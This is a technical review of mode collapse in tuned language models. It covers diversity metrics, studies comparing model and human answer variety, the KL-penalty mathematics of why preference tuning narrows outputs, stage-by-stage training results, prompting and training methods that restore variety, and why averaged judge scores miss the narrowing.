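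The Vendi score converts such similarities back into an effective number. It puts the similarities between all pairs of answers in a square table, divides the table by the number of answers, and applies the entropy formula above to the table's eigenvalues instead of to shares. When any two answers are either identical or completely different, the non-zero eigenvalues equal the shares, so the Vendi scores for the first two rows are again 2.0 and 1.26. Partial similarity lowers the score, so if the two groups of eight have a similarity of 0.7 to each other, the eigenvalues are 0.85 and 0.15 and the score is 1.53.

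A person or a model can also sort the answers into groups by the idea they express, then count the groups. This comes closest to what most people mean by variety, but the count depends on how finely the sorter divides ideas.

### New wording, same idea

"Time is a river that carries us all" and "Like a stream, the hours never stop flowing" express the same idea in almost entirely different words, so a measure of word overlap would treat them as different. Embeddings are better at detecting the shared meaning, but length and layout also affect them. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) piloted an embedding measure on free-form answers, and Ernie 4.5 looked like the most unusual model because of its wordiness and formatting. When it had to answer in one word, it gave mostly the same answers as other models.

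In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect on purpose. They asked 15 models for metaphors about twelve topics, then asked again with a prompt that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. One embedding measure, which estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in, more than tripled, from 13.8 to 44.8. But when a language model sorted the answers by their core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. These counts are uncertain because the sorting model could not classify 20% of the ordinary answers and about 40% of the poetic ones.

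### Summaries before and after reinforcement learning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made the first careful comparison of training stages in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, first on supervised examples and then with RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF version's summaries of a given post were much more alike than the supervised version's, in both wording and embeddings.

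A third measure used a model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. It scored a set of summaries as more varied if the set contained more contradictions. The two versions did not differ on this measure. But summaries of the same post should rarely contradict each other, so the result does not show that tuning left the ideas unchanged.

Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, one per post. The RLHF model's summaries were slightly more alike here too, which suggests that it wrote in a similar style whatever the subject. They found no meaningful difference in variety in early tests on general instructions, but suspected that the measures, which were designed for short texts, work badly on long answers. The comparison starts from a model that had already had supervised training, so it can't show how much variety the base model had.

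### Open questions put to many models

The best-known evidence on the kinds of questions people now ask chatbots comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended questions that real users had asked a chatbot, but used only 100 in their experiments on variety. Each model answered each of those 100 questions 50 times at a temperature of 1, and the main results cover 25 models.

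For each model and question, Jiang and colleagues averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Some overlaps were word for word. For example, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same motto when asked for one for a social media page about success and wealth.

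Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Randomly paired answers to different questions have similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but such answers have no subject in common, and Jiang and colleagues call this only a reference for the scale. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues used pairs of those models' answers that addressed the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

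A model's answers can have a high average similarity and still contain more than one idea. If 16 answers split evenly between two ideas, with identical wording within each group and a similarity of 0.7 between the groups, the average over all pairs is 0.84, which is above the threshold.

Some of the effect remains under the stricter comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceed 0.8 similarity two to three times as often as their own different-idea pairs. The ratio is rough because the 61% used for *Artificial Hivemind* comes from a run with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That figure also seems to be the share of questions whose average similarity exceeds 0.8, while the 20% to 32% for different-idea pairs is a share of individual pairs.

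Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the study's most quoted example. When the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, a two-dimensional plot of their answers had two main regions, one for rivers and a smaller one for weavers. Having a language model read the answers one by one revealed a different pattern. The table covers new answers from 15 recent models and the answers Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 open-weight models.

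| What time is compared to | 15 recent models, 750 answers | 43 open-weight models, 2,150 answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Effective number of comparisons | 6.2 | not given |

Of the 750 answers, 132 offered several metaphors instead of choosing one. Among the 617 that used a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.9, and 85% used the river. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but correcting it makes the answers look more concentrated, because the supposed second cluster was tiny in the original models' answers.

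Time, however, was an unusually favourable example for the hivemind claim. Only one of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried had a more dominant idea. On average across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers the sorting model could classify.

Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers. People have long compared time to a river, so a model that constantly does the same could be imitating human writing faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they didn't use them as a baseline.

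### One-word answers from 105 models

Parikh's census ran each of 96 prompts eight times on each of 105 models from more than twenty developers. Nearly all the prompts had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only". The census doesn't use embeddings, and counts two answers as the same only if the words match after small corrections for spelling and plurals.

The answers were highly concentrated. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees, "hammer" 95% of the tools and "rose" 92% of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories one answer took at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the top answer took 58%. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Answers from the 87 models by major developers were slightly more concentrated than those from the whole group, so small or unusual models did not cause this. The one-word rule did not cause it either, since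 the first tree the models named without the rule was an oak 95% of the time.

For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with those from an earlier psychological study, in which US undergraduates listed examples of each category around 2004. Counting only each person's first example, the most common answer made up an average of 36% of human responses, compared with 69% of the models' responses. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. For trees, 31% of people named oak first.

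The clearest exception was countries. Two thirds of the students named their own country, the United States, which the models named twice in 820 answers. The models' other answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada and other countries.

The comparison with people has weaknesses. The students wrote lists, while the models gave a single word. Small changes in wording can also shift the answers considerably. "Diamond" was 30% of the models' answers to "name a gemstone" but 88% when the prompt used the psychologists' phrase, "a precious stone". Parikh used the original wording for the six categories where it differed, but with only 44 of the models.

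These figures also combine repetition within each model and homogeneity across models, because the pool includes eight answers from every model. To isolate the second effect, Parikh gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The figure for models would be just as low if each model varied its own answers, provided their most frequent answers were the same.

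Mode collapse within a model can be measured by counting the different answers it gave in eight tries. On average, Claude Opus 4.5 gave about 1.2 different answers per category, close to the minimum of 1, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave about 1.6 and Microsoft's Phi-4 about 5. There is no comparable human figure because each student counted only once, and a person asked eight separate times for a tree might well say "oak" every time.

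The numbers describe models as users receive them, with whatever settings the provider applies. Parikh requested a temperature of 1. In a second run with a requested temperature of 0, which should remove nearly all random variation, the spread of answers did not change for 47 of the 105 models, apparently because their providers ignored the setting. Among 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

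Some newer models are more conventional than their predecessors, and others are less so. Parikh measures, in bits, how improbable each model's answers are given the answers of all the other models. Each extra bit means the answers are half as probable. OpenAI's scores fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, while Anthropic's rose from 1.19 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5.

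### Models that are too varied

A model's answers can also be more varied than they should be. Skobelev and colleagues call this over-dispersion, and they measure both errors with one ratio:

collision ratio = chance that two of the model's answers match ÷ chance that two answers from the target population match

A ratio above 1 means mode collapse and a ratio below 1 means over-dispersion. If people split 8 and 8 on a question and a model splits 15 and 1, the chance that two answers match is 0.88 for the model and 0.50 for people, so the ratio is about 1.8. For longer answers, the ratio uses average similarity instead of the chance of a match.

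The study compared four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, against human data. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four models gave answers that varied less than people's, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, where similarity was measured by code structure, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. A ratio below 1 means that the model's programs were less alike than those of human programmers, which was true of at least one model.

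This counts against the idea that tuned models are always too narrow. But the human programs were accepted solutions, while a small model's programs may differ from one another partly because some of them are wrong, and there are more ways to write a wrong program than a right one. Errors may also explain some of the difference between Phi-4 and the other models in Parikh's census, where Phi-4's answers were the most distinct. In a sample of 22 answers that only Phi-4 gave, 15 were valid, and most of the rest did not belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

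### Variety among answers that are good

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measure diversity only among outputs that meet a quality standard. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specify a function's input and let the model decide what the function does. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all the test inputs, even if their code differed.

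In its simplest form, their measure is

quality-adjusted diversity = number of different valid programs ÷ number of programs written

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 are valid and all 8 are distinct. It scores 8/32, or 0.25. A tuned model also writes 32 programs, of which 28 are valid but only 14 of those are distinct, so it scores 14/32, or 0.44. The tuned model gives a user more distinct valid programs, although half of its valid programs are duplicates and none of the base model's are.

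Tuned Llama and Tülu models scored higher than base models, and those trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than those with only supervised training. Among valid programs, however, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than supervised ones, so their higher overall score came from writing more programs that worked.

Shypula and colleagues adopted a pairwise version of the measure to avoid problems with sample size, but it can give a model a higher score for writing broken code. It counts two programs as different if one is valid and the other is not. A model that writes the same valid program half the time and broken code the rest of the time would score about 0.5, while one that always writes that valid program would score 0. The comparison among valid programs doesn't have this problem.

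They found the same pattern in stories written from 100 prompts, where GPT-4.1-mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. The tuned models' stories were much more alike before the adjustment for quality and more varied after it. This result depends on the preferences of a single judge, and no program can check the quality of a story.

By the definition at the start of this section, duplication among valid answers is the better sign of mode collapse, because it reflects how a model's output is spread across acceptable answers. On this measure, Shypula and colleagues agree with Kirk and colleagues that preference tuning narrows a model's output. They add that a base model's greater variety may not help much if most of it is unusable.

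### How much variety is right?

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, treat narrowness as a mismatch between the distribution a model produces and the one it should produce. Sometimes the prompt determines the correct distribution. A model asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10 should give 7 10% of the time, but Hu and colleagues note GPT-4o may give it more than 60% of the time. People also favour 7, so a model that copied them would still be wrong.

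Most open questions don't specify how the answers should be distributed. Comparing a tuned model with its base model isolates what tuning changed, which is the right comparison for a developer who wants to know which stage of training narrowed the answers. But the base model's spread is a poor ideal, because it reflects whatever was on the web and includes text that doesn't answer the question.

Human answers are the natural standard when a model stands in for people, for example as a simulated survey respondent, but they can be a bad standard for other uses. A model that matched Parikh's students would name the United States two thirds of the time when asked for a country, wherever the user lived. The standard also depends on which people are sampled, and a group broader than American undergraduates would probably have given more varied answers.

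Whether users need varied answers depends on the request. Someone who wants one example of a tree loses nothing if the answer is always "oak", but someone who asks for ten story ideas needs ten different ones. Requests like the second are common. Jiang and colleagues classified 15% of their open questions as brainstorming and 58% as creative writing, with some in both groups.

A user's satisfaction is not always a sufficient test either. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which models disproportionately suggested historically Black institutions to users who asked for advice on choosing a college and had implicitly revealed that they were Black. Even if each suggestion suits the user who receives it, the group hears about a narrower range of colleges than a human adviser would consider.

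## Why tuning narrows a model's answers, and whether the variety is lost

Tuning narrows a model's answers partly because maximising reward under a KL penalty turns a small difference in reward between two equally good answers into a large difference in how often the model gives them. A model trained on a narrow set of examples also tends to give a narrow set of answers. Much of the variety usually remains in the model, and a different prompt can bring some of it back, but after strong one-sided training, prompting may no longer recover it.

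### From a small reward gap to a large difference in probability

Call the strength of the KL penalty b. Training then maximises

average reward − b × average of ln(tuned probability ÷ starting probability)

where both averages run over the tuned model's answers. The second average is the divergence from the starting model. Since a reward r equals b × ln(e^(r/b)), the two terms combine into

−b × average of ln[tuned probability ÷ (starting probability × e^(reward/b))]

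Apart from a constant, this is −b times the divergence between the tuned model and a distribution proportional to starting probability × e^(reward/b). A divergence is never below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The ideal tuned model is therefore

tuned probability = starting probability × e^(reward/b) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1.

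Suppose someone asks a model for a metaphor for time. At first it answers "a river" with probability 0.6 and "a thief" with probability 0.4, and the two answers are equally good. The table shows what the formula gives for different rewards and penalties.

| River's reward minus thief's reward | b | River after tuning | Thief after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any value | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
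| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

A gap of 0.2 is small on the scale reward models use, where it means raters prefer the river 55% of the time. The ideal tuned model turns that 55–45 split into 92–8 or 99–1, depending on the penalty.

Penalties in practice are often much weaker. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe b = 0.001 as a common setting. At that strength, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a model that has learned its objective perfectly gives the higher-reward answer more than 10^43 times as often as the other. This narrowing therefore does not require a fault in the training algorithm.

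*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula but concludes the opposite, that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but the probability can still be negligible. With a gap of 0.2 and b = 0.01, the tuned model would compare time to a thief about once in 700 million answers.

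A stronger penalty would preserve more variety, but *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that it would also keep the model close to its starting point in the respects developers want to change.

### Why equally good answers get different rewards

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that the gap comes from the people who rate the answers. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before, and that they tend to judge easily processed text as truer and better. Raters may therefore favour typical wording even when it is no better, much as model judges favour text they find predictable. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and add it to the reward:

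reward = true quality + a × ln(starting probability)

Here a is the strength of the bias, and the starting model's probability serves as a measure of how typical an answer is. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal tuned model gives

tuned probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + a/b) × e^(true quality/b)

because e^((a/b) × ln(starting probability)) is the starting probability to the power a/b. Among equally good answers, only the power matters. If a and b are both 0.1, the power is 2, and the river's share rises from 0.60 to 0.69. If b falls to 0.01, the power is 11 and the river's share is 0.99. Typicality breaks the tie, and the answer that was already most common wins.

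*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of a was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5 Base. On the reward model's scale, a value of 0.57 means that if one answer's tokens are on average twice as probable as the other's, raters prefer it about 60% of the time.

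However, some of this preference could be justified, because a clear, well-organised answer may be both more helpful and more predictable than a muddled one with the same facts.

The estimates also can't go straight into the formula, because the formula uses the log probability of a whole answer and the test used log probability per token. If that is an average over the tokens, as it usually is, a value of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 for a 100-token answer. With b = 0.1, the power is then 1.057 rather than 6.7, which narrows the answers about as much as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.95. The power reaches 6.7 only if b is as low as 0.001. The test is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but how much this narrows the answers depends heavily on the penalty and the length of the answers.

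### Narrowing when the rewards are equal

Rewarding two answers equally should leave their proportions unchanged, but models have narrowed even when every good answer earned the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random. Either number, correctly formatted, earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the two numbers.

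Most runs settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula partly explains this, because equal rewards preserve the starting proportions. A correct answer that was rare at the start therefore stays rare relative to the common one, however weak the penalty. But the formula doesn't explain why some runs settled on the less common number, or why the runs ended up giving one number almost every time, since both require the proportions to change.

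Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look for the cause in the course of training rather than its ideal endpoint. They analyse training that maximises average reward alone. In that case, the relative frequency of two answers changes at this rate:

change in ln(river's probability ÷ thief's probability) = river's probability × river's advantage − thief's probability × thief's advantage

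An answer's advantage is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Suppose a model gives the river with probability 0.3, the thief with 0.2 and a bad answer with 0.5, and the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.5, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.5. The right-hand side is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so the river's lead over the thief grows, even though the two are equally good, because the model already gives the river more often. The river's larger share then makes its next update larger.

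Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even with equal rewards, but their equation supports only the weaker claim that the river's lead grows more and more slowly as the bad answer disappears, because the average reward approaches 1 and both advantages approach 0. If the river and the thief were the only possible answers, the advantages would be zero from the start and nothing would change. Sinha and colleagues also write that the equation still holds under a KL penalty, but a penalty changes the objective, and the ideal solution to the new objective keeps the river and the thief at their starting ratio of three to two.

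The two accounts therefore differ on what happens when answers earn equal rewards. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, a perfectly trained model with a penalty keeps the starting proportions, whereas Sinha and colleagues argue that the more common answer keeps gaining. The formula describes where training with a penalty should end, and the equation describes how training proceeds without one. The equation applies more directly to reasoning models, because many developers drop the penalty when they train them. When the penalty is present but very weak, chance and early drift could still determine the outcome in practice, which would fit the runs that ended on a single number.

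An experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues also suggests that the path of training matters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Every answer in the correct format earned the same reward, yet ordinary DPO made the invented people less varied. The model lost more variety when it kept generating new training examples than when it learned from a fixed set. When a model learns from its own latest answers, its training examples become less varied as its answers do.

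Another explanation, from *Beyond Mode Collapse*, is that the kind of KL divergence used in training is "mode-seeking" and reinforces the first good solution the model finds. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this behaviour is typical of models too simple to match a target with several peaks. They argue that a language model can match such a target, and that variety is usually lost because the target has only one high peak.

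Each account comes with a correction to the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of less common good answers just enough to make all good answers equally likely. In the river example with b = 0.1, the thief would need a bonus of 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.04. With this change, many runs of the number experiment gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. This result doesn't show which account is right, because a bonus for the rarer answer would counteract either cause. On chat prompts, the better of two versions raised the average number of distinct kinds of answer from 4.01 before training to 4.62, while standard methods lowered it slightly. But an embedding measure of variety fell from 0.220 to 0.193, about as much as under standard training.

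Sinha and colleagues divide an answer's reward by its frequency in the current batch. If 12 of 16 answers are the river and four are the thief, and each earns 1, the adjusted reward is 1.33 for each river answer and 4 for each thief answer. In a test on a grid with four equally good endpoints, standard training concentrated on one endpoint, while the adjusted version reached all four. The method is harder to apply to essays or stories, which almost never repeat exactly, so someone has to decide which ones count as the same.

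### Which stage of training narrows the answers

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the variety of answers from Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, through its training. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the data and a copy of the model after each stage. Three versions, Think, Instruct and RL-Zero, start from the same base model. Think learns to reason at length from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Instruct continues from Think's supervised stage with 2.2 million examples that come from a wider range of sources and contain no reasoning text. Think and Instruct then both go through DPO and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

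Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions of value. The table gives the average change in embedding diversity as a percentage of the base model's level.

| Line | Supervised examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
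| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came in supervised training, where typicality bias in preference data can't be the cause. Instruct lost far more variety than Think at the DPO stage, probably because supervised training had already removed most of Think's. The effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final models, although the wording of the answers often became more varied.

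Instruct starts from Think's supervised model, which had 38% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's own supervised stage raised this to 62%, so its −38 reflects a partial recovery. Karouzos and colleagues credit the broader data. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in format and purpose, and no experiment varied only the number of source models. Even with the broader data, Instruct's final diversity was slightly below Think's.

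The reinforcement learning results count against the claim that collapse is inevitable without a KL penalty. Think's reinforcement learning stage had none, yet diversity rose slightly. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity in the same stage. RL-Zero's 93% is also less impressive because the training did not improve the model much. Its versions solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

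Some of the answers lost in tuning were wrong. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss in variety remained when they counted only correct answers. The share was 83% for following simple instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming exercises and under 10% for another, where tuning mainly removed wrong programs. Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity on contested questions, where no answer key can separate errors from legitimate views.

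### Can a prompt bring the variety back?

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering made Think's answers less varied. They turned the reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning section into the prompt. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on geometry problems, but the answers were hardly more varied. They conclude that the collapse lies in the model's weights and that changes at inference time alone cannot fix it.

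The experiment supports the claim about weights better than the claim about use. It tested one change to the prompt, and that change didn't call for a wider range of answers. The weights determine a model's answers to every prompt, so a narrow range of answers to "Tell me a joke about coffee" doesn't show that the same weights couldn't produce other jokes for a different prompt.

*Verbalized Sampling* tested a prompt that asks for variety, in which the user requests five jokes with their probabilities instead of requesting one joke five times. In the paper's example, the direct request produced the same coffee joke each time, while the new request produced five different jokes. The reasoning is that a model giving a typical answer will tell the best-known joke when asked for one, but will give varied jokes when asked for a range.

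The table gives average diversity scores across the models tested, on a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 100. "List" means a request for five answers without probabilities.

| Task | One answer at a time | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The list alone accounts for about 60% of the gain for stories, two thirds for poems and nearly 90% for jokes. Human raters saw a bigger benefit from adding the probabilities for poems and stories, but little for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. Llama 8B did slightly better with the probabilities,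 at 93.8% against 92.4%. For questions like these, users can get most of the benefit by asking for many answers at once.

Even so, the prompt recovers only part of what tuning removed. Zhang and colleagues put the recovery at 66.8% of the base model's diversity. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on short stories. Asking for several stories at once, or for ideas before the story, made the tuned models more varied, but still less varied than the base models. The gap grew with model size, because larger base models were more varied while larger tuned models were mostly less varied. Larger models therefore had more variety to recover, which may be why they gained more from the prompt in *Verbalized Sampling*.

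These experiments measure what a model does when the user leaves the choice open, not whether it can still give a particular answer on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish default collapse, in which a model favours one view unless told otherwise, from steerability loss, in which it can no longer adopt another view even when told to. A model that recommends meat dishes by default but switches when told the user is vegan has only default collapse, the milder problem.

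Their experiments used everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side, then asked new questions with and without an instruction to take a given side. Under supervised training, the models soon chose the trained side by default on nearly every question. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when the prompt told them to take the other side. Reinforcement learning and DPO had similar effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the models even harder to steer.

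Dierking and colleagues then tested whether steering failed because the model refused the instruction or because it didn't understand which option the instruction called for. They gave the model the same two options and asked which one expressed a stated view. Its ability to answer fell along with its steerability, and steering rarely worked on a question where the model had failed to identify the right option. Outright refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

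By the end of training, Llama-3.1 scored near zero on both the recognition and steering tests. A little more training on the recognition questions raised both scores above 90% on questions it had not seen, while its default mostly stayed the same. A few updates could hardly have taught the model the other view from nothing, so it must have kept that view even when ordinary instructions could no longer bring it out. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the improvement may come from practice with that wording. Some models that no longer picked the other side's option could still argue for that side in their own words, although this ability declined later.

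This training was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues do not claim that it represents the models people use, whose tuning combines many goals. The results are consistent with those of *Verbalized Sampling* if stronger training makes the variety harder to recover. Asking for several answers brings back a good part of the variety after ordinary tuning, but after heavy training towards one view, even an explicit instruction fails and recovery takes more training.

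### Training that keeps more variety

Lanchantin and colleagues' Diverse Preference Optimization changes which answers DPO trains on. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Diverse Preference Optimization pairs the most unusual of the high-scoring answers with the most common of the low-scoring ones, so the model learns to prefer answers that are both good and rare. For example, it might learn to prefer a good, unusual metaphor about a thief to a clumsy, common one about a river.

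When asked to invent people, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had named more than 10% of them Astrid. The new method produced up to 45.6% more variety than DPO with continually refreshed examples. But that version of DPO had narrowed the model's answers, so it is more useful to compare the new method with the model before training. That gain was up to 30%. For stories, the reported increase in diversity is 74.6%, with win rates similar to those of standard methods.

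A newer method, from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), trains a model to give different answers when the prompt assigns it different numbered roles. An answer earns a reward for being unlike the others only if it passes a quality threshold. On an embedding-based measure of diversity, the method scored 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best version of Diverse Preference Optimization. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, while the Qwen3-8B model it started from gave 18. Without a role in the prompt, the model gives a single answer, so a user with a factual question can avoid the variety.

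Springer and colleagues start earlier, while the base model is still learning to predict text. They begin each document with short notes on its topic, field, events and people, so the model learns to write such notes before the text. Supervised tuning then trains the model to write good answers from given notes, but does not directly train how it chooses the notes. Given a prompt, the tuned model first writes notes, drawing on the broad range it learned from the web, and then writes a polished answer that fits them.

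On short stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters trained this way closed about 85% of the diversity gap between ordinary tuning and the base model. Springer and colleagues report up to six times less collapse than with ordinary supervised tuning, and the results improved with model size. The method needs notes throughout the original training data, so it is unsuitable for repairing an existing model. They focus on supervised tuning, so their results don't show whether the variety would survive a later stage that rewards some plans more than others.

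## Why judge scores miss or reward the narrowing

An average of scores given one answer at a time can't reveal mode collapse, because it depends on how good each answer is and not on whether the answers differ. A stronger claim is that judges reward narrowed models, because judges tend to score familiar text higher and narrowed models tend to produce it. Parts of this claim have support, but no published study appears to have tested the most important step, which is whether a model becomes narrower when it is trained on scores from a judge related to it than on scores from an unrelated judge.

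### Why an average never favours variety

For a single prompt, a model's expected score is

average score = sum over all answers of (probability of the answer × score of the answer)

A model's average judge score weights the score of each possible answer by how likely the model is to give it, so the average can't exceed the highest single score. A model that always gives its best-scoring answer reaches that maximum, and spreading its probability over other answers can't improve the result. Suppose one model writes the same story ten times and the judge gives it 8.5 each time, while another writes ten different stories that average 8.3. The first model scores higher, although a user who wanted ten ideas would get only one from it. If every story scored 8.5, the two models would tie, because the average doesn't measure variety.

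Win rates have the same property. Against a fixed opponent, each answer has some chance of winning, and the win rate is the weighted average of those chances. Detecting collapse requires comparing answers to the same prompt with each other, so a better judge or more prompts won't help.

Variety can matter even when a problem has only one right answer. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built sets of solutions to mathematics problems. The sets had the same size and average solution quality but covered different numbers of approaches, such as algebraic and geometric ones. Sets with more approaches gave better results when a method such as majority voting combined each set into one final answer. Two models with the same average score can therefore differ in how much a user gains by asking several times.

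Routine monitoring can also miss a loss of variety. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study of deployed systems by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five successive checks while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from those that the right added measurement would reveal. Mode collapse is the second kind, because anyone who can sample a model repeatedly can look for it.

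### The argument that judges reward collapse

The stronger argument runs as follows:

1. Judges give familiar text higher scores than it deserves.
2. Collapsed models write text that tuned models find familiar.
3. Judges are themselves tuned models, with similar habits.
4. Judge scores therefore overstate collapsed models, and training on those scores deepens the collapse.

### Do judges overrate familiar text?

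The direct evidence that judges favour predictable text more than people do comes from older models. Wataoka and colleagues found this in judges such as Vicuna but couldn't run the test on GPT-4. Much of the other evidence concerns related models, whose text is usually familiar to the judge. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, measures how much more each judge favours a related model than human raters do, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. The result is positive for most pairs of models and most criteria.

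*User as Code* (2026) found no self-preference on questions that test an assistant's memory. In the paper, Claude Opus 4.7 re-graded 7,700 answers that Gemini 3 Flash had both written and graded. On one of the two benchmarks, the judges' chance-corrected agreement was between 0.89 and 0.97. Such questions usually have a definite answer, so they leave little room for a judge's taste.

In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), experts rated human stories 1.25 points above those by language models on a five-point scale, while model judges rated the models' stories 1.85 points above the human ones. Non-expert readers also rated the models' stories higher, by 1.19 points, so familiarity with model-written text may not be the only reason for the judges' preference. The models' stories were also wordier and more complex, which may have impressed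 both the model judges and the non-experts.

The best objection is that predictable text is often better. Jiang and colleagues found that people tended to give higher ratings to more predictable answers to open questions. A judge's preference for such answers is a mistake only if it is stronger than their quality justifies. Familiarity also can't be the dominant influence on every judge. A judge's own text is usually about the most familiar it will evaluate, yet Yang and colleagues found that some judges favour other models' answers over their own when the answers are of equal quality.

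### Do collapsed models write familiar text?

A collapsed model, by definition, assigns high probability to its own answers. Its average surprisal on those answers, −ln(probability), is the entropy of its distribution, which falls as the answers narrow.

When the judge is a different model from the writer, collapse makes the writer's text more familiar to the judge only to the extent that both models favour the same answers, which they often do. Suppose the judge, asked to name a fruit, would say "mango" with probability 0.9 and "fig" with probability 0.05. If the writer splits its answers evenly between the two, the judge's average surprise (negative log probability) is 1.55. Collapsing onto "mango" lowers that to 0.11, while collapsing onto "fig" raises it to 3.00.

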